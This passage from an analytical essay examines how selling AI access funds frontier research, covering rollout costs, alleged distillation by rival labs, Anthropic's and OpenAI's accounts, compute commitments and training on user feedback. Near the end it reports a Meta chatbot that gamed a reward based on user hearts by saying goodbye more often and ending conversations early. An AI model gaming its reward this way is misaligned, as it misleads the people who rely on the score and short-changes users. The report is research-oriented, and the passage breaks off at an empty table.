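Hardware can help in the same way. Dean lists the same cost of ownership, about $40,000, for Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, but the H200 can read its memory a third faster. If memory speed were the only limit on generation, it would take a quarter less time on the H200, and the cost of reinforcement learning would fall by about 17%. Rollouts can also run on hardware that would be awkward to use for training. A mix of GPUs that volunteers had connected over the internet generated INTELLECT-2's rollouts, while a dedicated cluster updated the model's parameters.

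Some of the largest savings in serving are hard to use in training, though. Reflection released a compressed version of Beam that stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers. At 50 tokens per second for each user, it produced six times as much text per chip as the original, but its most likely next token matched the original's only 96.8% of the time. This hardly affects customers, because the compressed model does about as well on most tests. In reinforcement learning, however, training updates depend on the probability the model gave each token it wrote, and small differences can distort them. Among other steps to keep generation and training consistent, Reflection ran parts of the model at higher numerical precision during both. It reports the sixfold gain for serving only.

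Serving customers and generating rollouts also have different speed requirements. A customer wants a quick reply, whereas training requires enough finished rollouts for the next update, regardless of which finish first. Gholipour and colleagues conclude that developers cannot transfer serving methods to rollouts unchanged.

It is also unclear how much of the shared progress to credit to deployment. Even without customers, laboratories would want cheap rollouts and researchers would work on them. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient, including TLT. Deployment's contribution could be substantial for general serving software, which many companies have paid people to improve, but it is probably small for methods that researchers designed specifically for training.

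### Distillation by rivals

Serving also lets other developers generate synthetic data with a model they did not build, so one company's spending on deployment can contribute to another's research. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

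According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade responses against a set of criteria. The grading supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Anthropic says such campaigns may also aim to produce tens of thousands of tasks for a rival's reinforcement learning.

These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. It says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Even if the numbers are right, they do not show how much the rival models improved, and there is little outside evidence on that. Denain and Wu mention a finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but point out that it could have learned this from AI-written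 text on the web.

Distillation should help followers much more than the frontier. A follower can get worked examples of what the leading model already does, and skip many of the experiments that the leader needed to get there. The leader gains no new ability when a rival copies its answers. The leader can also distil its own models without serving anyone, as Reflection did with Beam. It trained separate versions for technical work and for conversation, then taught one model to imitate both. The combined model beat the technical version on some coding tests (67% against 62% on one), so a student can sometimes do better than its teacher. A follower could likewise use a rival's model to set and grade tasks for its own reinforcement learning, and end up with a better model than the rival's.

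Anthropic's account suggests that MiniMax was still trying to keep up. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

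## Sales revenue as money for later training runs

Reflection trained Beam without customers, but it still needed money for the chips. A laboratory that sells access to its models can pay for training chips with the revenue that remains after the cost of making those sales. When a business pays $1 to use Claude, Anthropic spends part of it running the chips that produce the answers. If the business bought access through a cloud company such as Amazon, that company keeps a fee. Anthropic spends another part on sales staff and advertising, and can spend the rest on research.

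### A dollar of sales at Anthropic

The rest was 2 cents in the first half of 2025 and 66 cents a year later, when revenue was 14 times as high. The amounts below, in billions of dollars, combine figures from Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times. "All other costs" is the amount needed to make the rows add up to the operating loss.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
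| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Left after these costs | 0.02 | 10.7 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| All other costs, at most | about 1 | about 5.5 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 |

Anthropic spent 88 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving its models in early 2025 and 15 cents in early 2026. Partner fees and marketing rose from 10 cents of each dollar to 20, mostly because of $2.7 billion in extra fees to partners. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue. If they received all the extra fees, they kept about a third of the revenue from their sales, and direct sales therefore leave Anthropic much more money for research.

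The 66-cent figure probably already accounts for the cost of free Claude use. Tom's Hardware put that cost at no more than $119 million in the first half of 2025, almost equal to Anthropic's entire sales and marketing spending for the period. This suggests that free use is counted as a marketing cost. If Anthropic records it elsewhere, up to another $0.64 billion must be subtracted from the $10.7 billion.

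The $10.7 billion was enough to pay the research compute bill with $4.8 billion left over. However, Anthropic also had about $5.5 billion of other costs, mainly salaries and shares given to staff. If Anthropic paid those costs first, it had $5.2 billion left for research compute, or 88% of the bill. A year earlier, money from customers could have paid for at most 2% of the research compute bill. Subtracting all salaries first is strict, because many of them go to the researchers who use the compute.

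How Anthropic divides the cost of shared chips between research and serving affects the 66 cents, but not the gap that investors had to fill. Moving $1 billion of chip costs from research to serving would reduce both the research bill and the money left over after serving costs by $1 billion.

Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on its operations from January to March 2026, then made its first operating profit, $974 million, from April to June. From July to September it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* lists expensive short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for a donation programme among the main causes of that loss. The charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

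Cash flow has therefore been stronger than the operating results. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Some of this money came from interest on savings that investors had supplied, not from customers. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the company earned more than $1 billion of interest in the first half of the year. American accounting rules count interest received as operating cash flow, so it probably made up about a quarter of the $3.9 billion total that Zvi gives for those six months.

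In 2024, serving customers used up money that Anthropic could have spent on research. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, was −94%, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, so each dollar of sales cost $1.94 to serve. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives an operating loss of $2.98 billion for 2024 and $8.06 billion for 2025. The 2025 loss included $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. Investors therefore paid for nearly all the research behind the models that customers were buying in early 2026.

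### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI's sales left nothing for research in 2025. The journalist Zitron (2026) published part of the company's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times then confirmed them. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, about $160 million less than its cost of revenue ($7.5 billion) and its spending on sales and marketing ($5.73 billion) combined. Research and development cost another $19.18 billion and administration $1.57 billion, which brought total costs to $34 billion and the operating loss to $20.92 billion.

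The 2024 accounts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Revenue was $3.7 billion, while marketing and cost of revenue together came to $3.76 billion. Research and development cost $7.81 billion.

These figures count against a literal reading of Friar's claim that OpenAI's revenue funds its next wave of compute. Revenue more than tripled between the two years, but the cost of serving customers and finding new ones used up all of it, leaving none for research. The loop she describes could still work if investors supplied the money because sales were growing.

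OpenAI also chose to give away a lot of computing. It had more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) calculate from press reports that free users accounted for about $4 billion of the more than $8 billion OpenAI spent on inference in 2025. Without free users, OpenAI might have had nearly $4 billion in sales revenue left for research, about a fifth of that year's research and development budget. But it would also have lost the free users who later pay, so the net saving would have been smaller.

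Much of OpenAI's loss involved no cash. Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, gives a loss of $8 billion after excluding items such as shares paid to staff and computing credits from Microsoft. The smaller figure shows more accurately how fast OpenAI was using up its money, but it is less useful for working out who paid for its research because it leaves out the credits. These run experiments just as well as purchased computing does, and customers did not pay for them.

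OpenAI has postponed its share offering to 2027 and has not published accounts for 2026. In November 2025, DonanımHaber reported forecasts that the company would lose $14 billion in cash in 2026 and $115 billion in total by 2029. In June 2026, Exame reported that OpenAI expected to break even in 2030. Both forecasts predate the second half of 2026, and such forecasts can quickly become outdated. For example, the same Exame article reported that Anthropic expected to become profitable in 2028, but Anthropic made an operating profit in the quarter ending that month.

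### Whether a model repays its own development

A laboratory can lose money every year even if each of its models is a good investment, because it is paying to develop the next model while it sells the current one. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have suggested that each model earns back its own development cost and that the annual loss comes from the larger cost of developing the next one.

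Sevilla and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, tested the claim on GPT-5. They compared OpenAI's gross profit while GPT-5 was its leading model with its spending on research and development in the months before GPT-5's release. The model passes if the gross profit is at least as large as the spending.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI does not report sales by model, so Sevilla and colleagues counted everything it sold in those four months. Monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, which gives roughly $6 billion for the period. They used a reported gross margin of 33% for 2025 to estimate inference costs of $8.8 billion for the whole year. They assigned part of this to GPT-5's four months in proportion to revenue and added $200 million for other equipment, which brought costs to a little over $4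 billion and left a gross profit of about $2 billion.

They assumed that work on GPT-5 began only after OpenAI released o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development from then until August, so the gross profit repaid about 40% of the development cost. At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay all of it, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

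Some of the work behind GPT-5 surely began before April, and including it would make the result worse. But the calculation also counts all of OpenAI's research in those four months as a cost of GPT-5, although some of it will help later models. Gross profit also overstates what sales contributed, because salaries for running the products, marketing and administration took another $1.7 billion, by the same estimates, and OpenAI owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under a separate agreement.

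The audited accounts became public three months after Sevilla and colleagues last revised their numbers, and they barely change the result. They imply a gross margin of 43%, which would raise GPT-5's gross profit to about $2.6 billion. But research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, not the estimated $15 billion, so four months of it would cost about $6.4 billion. GPT-5's gross profit still covers about 40% of that cost.

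Anthropic easily passes the same kind of test. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was $13.9 billion, more than the $12.6 billion it spent on everything in 2025. Six months of gross profit therefore repaid the 2025 research, however that research is divided between models. Outsiders had not expected this. Sevilla and colleagues thought Anthropic was plausibly in a similar position to OpenAI, and noted that in December 2025 Anthropic had projected a gross margin of around 40%. The data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated 44% for the second quarter of 2026, before the prospectus showed 85% for the half-year. Part of the difference may come from partner fees, which Anthropic does not include in its cost of revenue.

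Anthropic's result depended as much on fast growth as on its margin. Sales come after development, so a fast-growing laboratory's revenue can be large relative to its earlier development costs. Anthropic's revenue grew almost fivefold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If it had only doubled, an 85% margin would have produced $5.8 billion, less than half of what the company spent in 2025. High margins therefore do not guarantee that later models will repay their cost, particularly if research budgets keep rising after sales growth slows.

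### The delay between earning money and using it

Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so between mid-2024 and mid-2025 it ordered much of the capacity it used in early 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, so those orders relied on investors' money and a sales forecast. Because Anthropic pays for capacity as it arrives, revenue from customers in 2026 covered most of the bills. Revenue from autumn 2026 mainly helps the company order capacity for late 2027 and early 2028, so a good quarter of sales may take more than a year to affect frontier capability.

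The delay also makes revenue per compute dollar swing widely. This ratio is a company's revenue divided by its spending on all compute, including research. When it is above $1, revenue exceeds compute spending, though the company still has other costs. Anthropic's ratio rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had fixed its supply of compute in advance, so when demand surged, revenue rose much faster than costs. Some of the money available for research in early 2026 was therefore a windfall from underestimating demand.

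In the third quarter the ratio fell to $1.72, and Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute. The premium on that compute could by itself explain the fall in the ratio. At the 50% premium used as an example earlier, Anthropic would have paid about $1.7 billion extra, and without that the ratio would have been $2.07. A dollar of sales revenue spent on compute for immediate use buys less research than a dollar committed a year earlier.

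A company also risks ordering too much compute. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over those twelve months, slightly less than the commitments. To keep the ratio at $1.72 of revenue per dollar due, revenue would have to reach $120 billion, which requires growth of about 24% each quarter. Revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third.

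Amodei described this risk on a podcast in early 2026. If growth came a year late, or ran at 5 times a year when the company had planned for 10, he said, "then you go bankrupt". Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6 times a year, which is below his lower figure but well above the 24% a quarter needed to keep pace with existing commitments. With about $132 billion in savings at the end of September, Anthropic could survive a bad year. It might use unsold capacity for research for a while, but it would be paying for that from savings rather than sales.

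### Cheaper models and the pressure on margins

This funding depends on customers continuing to pay far more than it costs to serve them. Critics often argue that they won't, because rivals will offer similar models for less. Exame reports that OpenAI was considering drastic cuts to its token prices to compete with Anthropic. Jacobs writes that some business customers have begun to resist paying by the token. Muppidi and Hirsch report that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their spending at any time, and that five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

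A price cut would reduce the money left for research by a larger percentage than it reduced revenue. Suppose Anthropic had charged half as much for the same amount of use in the first half of 2026, and that partner fees had also halved. Revenue would have been $8.1 billion. After paying $2.4 billion for serving, about $1.35 billion in partner fees and $0.5 billion for other marketing, Anthropic would have had about $3.9 billion left. The 50% price cut would therefore have reduced the money left for research by about 64%. Before paying any salaries, Anthropic could have covered about two-thirds of its research compute bill, whereas at the original price it could have covered the whole bill with money left over.

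Sevilla and colleagues reply that competition between laboratories need not eliminate profits. Few laboratories sell frontier models, and industries with few sellers often have high margins. Laboratories can also specialise, as Anthropic has in coding, and one might find a better algorithm or obtain more compute than the others. If models learn to improve continually from a customer's own work, customers will also find it harder to switch suppliers.

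Financial Express reports that Anthropic had a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. More than half of Anthropic's larger customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. These figures are good evidence that customers value the product, but weaker evidence that high prices will last, because Anthropic was short of compute throughout this period and had little reason to cut prices.

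Serving costs are falling too, which lets a laboratory charge less and keep the same percentage margin. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, which it attributed to a lower price and better efficiency "while preserving our margins". But the same percentage margin on a lower price leaves less money per task for research. If the price and the serving cost of a task both fall by 40%, customers must run about 67% more tasks to leave the laboratory with the same amount.

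So far, the evidence supports the reply more than the objection. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes costs such as shares given to staff, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, but the company blamed expensive compute, not lower prices. The reply will face a harder test as the capacity Anthropic has ordered arrives in 2027. The company warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it.

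When a frontier laboratory loses customers, the effect on the frontier also depends on which rival they choose. If they move from Anthropic to OpenAI at similar prices, much of their spending can still pay for frontier research. But if they switch to a cheap model from a developer that copies the leaders, the frontier laboratories lose that revenue, and the customers save most of it.

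## How revenue draws in investors and compute suppliers

A laboratory that loses a customer to a cheap rival can lose outside funding as well as that customer's payments. Investors, lenders and compute suppliers judge a company's future earnings partly by its current sales, so a dollar of sales can attract more than a dollar of outside funding. This funding could help even a company such as OpenAI, whose sales left nothing for research in 2025.

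Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent sales expressed as a yearly amount. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees over 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The company raised $1.38 for each dollar of run-rate revenue by selling about 7% of itself. In the first half of 2026, it had 66 cents left from each dollar of sales after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Sales at the May run rate would therefore take about two years to bring in $65 billion after those costs.

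Sales don't explain the whole $1.38, because investors were also betting on the future. PitchBook estimated that the $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. That is five to seven times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though less revenue would be enough at the higher margin that the prospectus later showed. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. An investor who expects a laboratory to automate much of that work might fund the laboratory even if it had no customers today.

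The reaction to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives some indication of how much current sales affect the company's value. After Bloomberg reported that revenue had grown by about 45% in the quarter, well below its earlier pace, prediction markets implied a fall of only about 4% in Anthropic's value, according to Zvi. He thinks the fall was small because people already knew that Anthropic had been through a difficult period. Anthropic sold about $118 billion of new shares in November, and at a price 4% lower, those shares would have raised about $4.7 billion less.

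### Anthropic's reserve

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent only $9.4 billion more than it had earned since its founding in 2021. This is consistent with the $80.7 billion net loss it reported for the first half of 2026, because $72.4 billion of that loss came from convertible notes, according to Hindustan Times. These notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. They became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss. Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure bill for those months was $8.95 billion, so data-centre computing was not the main cause of the loss, although Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) says it was.

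Anthropic raised 46% of all its capital to date in the $65 billion round it announced on 28 May. The recent timing of that round explains only part of the unspent sum. If the full $65 billion was in the bank by 30 June, Anthropic also still held about $67 billion of the $76 billion it had raised before.

Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the reserve would pay for research compute for about eleven years, so investors had already supplied enough money for research on that scale, even if customers contributed nothing more. But Anthropic could hardly stay at the frontier on a flat budget, and it also has salaries to pay. Its research compute bill had grown about fivefold in a year, and if it kept growing at that rate, the reserve would last about 19 months.

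Anthropic's compute orders lead to a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered all the capacity. The reserve would cover about fifteen months at that rate. Anthropic's money could last longer, because the bills will grow gradually as capacity arrives and much of that capacity will serve paying customers. Still, Anthropic clearly signed these contracts expecting far more revenue or capital than it had in June.

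Share sales have since almost doubled the reserve. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold shares at $83 each, raising about $91.6 billion before fees. It raised another $26.0 billion from private share sales to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Several of these investors also supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so some of their money will return to them as payments, which makes it hard to add the sums together. With the roughly $132 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September, the new money would cover about 29 months of the $103 billion a year.

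When Anthropic went public, the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, and analysts were questioning whether spending on AI would pay off, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic still sold its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they rose 17% on the first day. Its sales growth may have set it apart from other AI companies, but one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors will pay the next time it needs money.

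### What suppliers accept and what they require

Compute suppliers extend a different kind of credit by agreeing to provide capacity for years ahead to a customer that cannot yet afford it. By 10 November, Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about 26 times its revenue in the twelve months to September. National Law Review reports that Anthropic expects that it may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed dollar commitment.

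Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the October prospectus and got a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. Nscale and Lambda, in the table below, are smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Supplier | Amount, in billions | When Anthropic can end the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | about $161.2 | Only on default |
| Google and other TPU suppliers, 2028–2031 | $125–150 (estimate) | Not stated |
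| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a building in time; otherwise after a serious breach or late delivery |
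| AMD | over $20, not fixed | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

Rijo reports that Google's minimum rose to $121.3 billion a week later. The SpaceXAI deal, about 15% of the total, is the only one that Anthropic can clearly end at will. It accounts for about $37 billion of the $103 billion a year, so ending it would have made the June reserve last about two years instead of fifteen months. But SpaceXAI can end the deal on the same terms, and it might one day want its chips back because it trains frontier models itself. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) says Reuters found in an earlier, confidential prospectus that about 80% of a planned $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

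The big cloud companies mainly require a minimum payment. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft most of the money it has promised them even if it doesn't use the chips (The Indian Express, 2026). Few of Anthropic's own customers guarantee it a minimum payment. Some large ones do, but 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based sales, Observer reports. If customers cut back, Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies most of what it promised.

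Lenders have sometimes wanted a richer company to guarantee debt that depends on Anthropic's payments. Cape Fear Advisors describe a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, most of the lenders could turn to Broadcom for repayment. Anthropic's own bonds are rated BB+, according to Zvi, one step below the investment grade that cautious lenders prefer. Sales growth has helped Anthropic borrow, but part of its credit comes from its suppliers.

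The timing of Anthropic's contracts is consistent with sales attracting suppliers. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. Its run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, to more than $47 billion in May. Both grew about fivefold. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because rising demand made Anthropic want more compute and also made suppliers more willing to provide it. The capital Anthropic raised in the same months would also have reassured suppliers.

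The contracts could contribute more to research than the cash left over from sales. If training, research and internal use kept the two-thirds share of compute they had in early 2026, they would get about $68 billion of the $103 billion a year, nearly six times their earlier pace. Even with a half share, they would get more than four times the earlier pace.

### Laboratories with few or no sales

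The $3 billion that Ilya Sutskever's company SSI raised without customers shows that sales are not necessary for raising the first few billion dollars.

Anthropic's early years support the same conclusion. Its founders quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars after leaving OpenAI, as WGCU reports, and launched Claude only in 2023. Revenue was $41 million that year and $386 million in 2024, according to Business Today. Its operating loss in 2024 was nearly eight times its revenue, so investors were paying for almost everything. They may still have cared about sales, which had grown more than ninefold in a year, so Anthropic's case is weak evidence about whether investors would pay for research with no prospect of customers.

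A laboratory without customers can also afford to train a large model. Reflection used about 10.3 million chip-hours for Beam's pre-training and reinforcement learning, which would cost about $31 million at $3 per chip-hour. If those stages used a tenth of its research compute, roughly the share used by OpenAI's final runs in 2024, all of its research compute would cost about $310 million. Investors have been willing to risk that much on research, but Beam is well behind the frontier.

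People who think revenue is necessary can reply that these sums are too small, since SSI's $3 billion would pay for about three months of Anthropic's research compute at the early 2026 rate. They can also point out that SSI's investors had already seen other laboratories find customers. Investors might still have funded frontier research on Anthropic's scale without any sales, but no stand-alone laboratory has yet shown that they would.

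### Research paid for by other businesses

Google and Meta are a better test because their advertising profits, which predate chatbots, can pay for research on that scale. Google also earns money from its cloud business. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Meta's laboratory had somewhat less. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Meta then shifted its priorities strongly towards frontier AI, although it did not pay for the chips with revenue from its chatbot.

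So a company can reach or approach the frontier without revenue from AI subscriptions. This weakens the case that the frontier as a whole depends on AI customers, even if Anthropic does. If nobody had ever sold access to a language model, Google and Meta would probably still have had the largest research budgets.

However, their other profits are partly connected to deployment. Epoch AI points out that the programs that choose Instagram posts are large transformers and are very good at keeping people on the app. Running them for Meta's users is also deployment, and it helps sell the advertisements that pay for Meta's research. Google's cloud business sells computing to Anthropic. The $121.3 billion minimum comes to about $16.5 billion a year if spread evenly to July 2033, and SpaceXAI would receive more than twice that each year at full delivery. Some of what businesses pay for Claude will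 therefore go to companies that build rival models.

Google and Meta also needed a reason to spend so much. Epoch AI traces the investment boom to ChatGPT, which soon had hundreds of millions of users and helped bring in billions of dollars of revenue. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Google and Meta already had the money and might have spent it on frontier research anyway, but without ChatGPT they would have had less evidence that the research would be profitable and no fast-growing rival to catch.

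There is also a limit to how much AI spending advertising and cloud profits can fund. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, and that this spending already takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading it. Their spending has been growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, if it takes just over half of their profits now and profits stay flat, it would take all of them within about 16 months. The companies would then have to borrow, slow their spending or earn more, and much of any extra income would probably have to come from selling AI.

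## User conversations and ratings as training data

Selling AI gives a laboratory money and records of what people ask for and how they react to the answers. Advertising profits can pay for chips but do not provide these records. If training on the records makes frontier models more capable, a laboratory without customers would lack data that investors' money may not easily replace.

### Which conversations a laboratory may use

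A laboratory needs permission to train on a conversation, and it has to keep the conversation long enough to use it. Under the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had adopted by late 2025, permission depended mainly on the type of account:

| | Personal accounts | Business accounts and developer access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user switches this off | No training by default |
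| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user allows it, and then keeps them for up to five years instead of 30 days | No training by default |
| Google (Gemini) | May train on chats while the user's activity setting is on, and keeps those that human reviewers have read for up to three years | No training on business or paid developer use without permission, but may train on free developer use |

Under OpenAI's terms, if a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Before Anthropic announced its rule on training with consumers' chats in August 2025, it trained on them only in limited cases, such as when users sent feedback, yet its models were already among the most capable. This is fairly strong evidence that a lab can reach the frontier with little data from ordinary chats.

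The companies do not publish how much use these rules exclude, but their revenue gives a rough idea. Usage-based sales bring in 79% of Anthropic's revenue. If nearly all of those sales are to businesses, the default rules exclude the use behind almost four-fifths of the company's revenue, plus the use behind business subscriptions. OpenAI can probably train on a much larger share of its conversations, because most of its users have free personal accounts. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of chats, but it does suggest that Anthropic cannot train on much of the difficult professional work that customers give Claude.

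Even with permission, a company uses only a fraction of what it collects. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta selects conversations to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Filters first remove material that fails privacy and safety checks. A program then groups prompts with similar meanings and discards near-duplicates. Finally, the team adjusts the mix so that, for example, no single character accounts for more than 3% of the conversations.

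### From a reaction to an update

Explicit ratings are the simplest signal to use, but they are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Its dataset has a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so 100,000 hearts represent about 100 million messages. A large consumer product can collect that many quickly, but a small laboratory cannot.

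The team used these examples to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. This one estimated the probability that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts each version received from real users.

The team then used the reward model to update a 70-billion-parameter model. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to produce the highest-scoring one. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety scored answers to other prompts. One such update took 256 H100s a day or two, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chip-hours, which costs $12,000 to $25,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This is a trivial expense for a large laboratory once it has the data.

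The last step was a live A/B test. Meta randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the version with a small weight received 9.7% more hearts, and the version with three times that weight received 28% more. Because hearts were rare, the 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

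Users reveal much more in their follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations that researchers gathered by offering free access in exchange for the logs. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback, for example by rephrasing the request or asking for more detail. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1.25% praised the answer.

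A follow-up message is harder to learn from than a heart because it has no score. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, derive a score from the model itself. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer had it known what the user would say:

token's score = log(probability given the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

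If the user's follow-up message lowers a token's probability from 60% to 20%, the token's score is about −1.1, and training makes it less likely. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The extra words receive negative scores, but the "yes" does not. When the user changes the subject, the scores stay close to zero, so the message has little effect on training.

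One message can also call for several different changes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a fact, asks for a cooking analogy and then requests an unrelated poem. The correction should change how the model answers everyone, but the analogy suits only some people and the poem has no bearing on the original answer. The paper's method separates these parts before training so that one person's taste does not become the default.

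### What users like and what hard tests measure

A model can receive more hearts without becoming more capable. In Meta's experiment, a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices scored the version with 9.7% more hearts 4% lower on helpfulness, and the version with 28% more hearts 16% lower. Both versions also scored lower on safety, although Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

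The stronger version had also learned to say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes tried to end a conversation before the user had finished. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Meta's AI characters improved more broadly over 15 versions. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, and by the end the characters followed instructions 84.8% of the time, up from 59.2%. But Nie and colleagues relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, because they found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. They used two of the five user signals they list, and only to select training examples.

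Jin and colleagues separated the value of users' reactions from the value of their questions by training versions of a small Llama model on WildChat requests, with and without information about the people who had sent them. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better. The first column comes from a model imitating the user's judgement, and the other two are general tests of how well a model follows instructions.

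| Training | Imitated user's judgement | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
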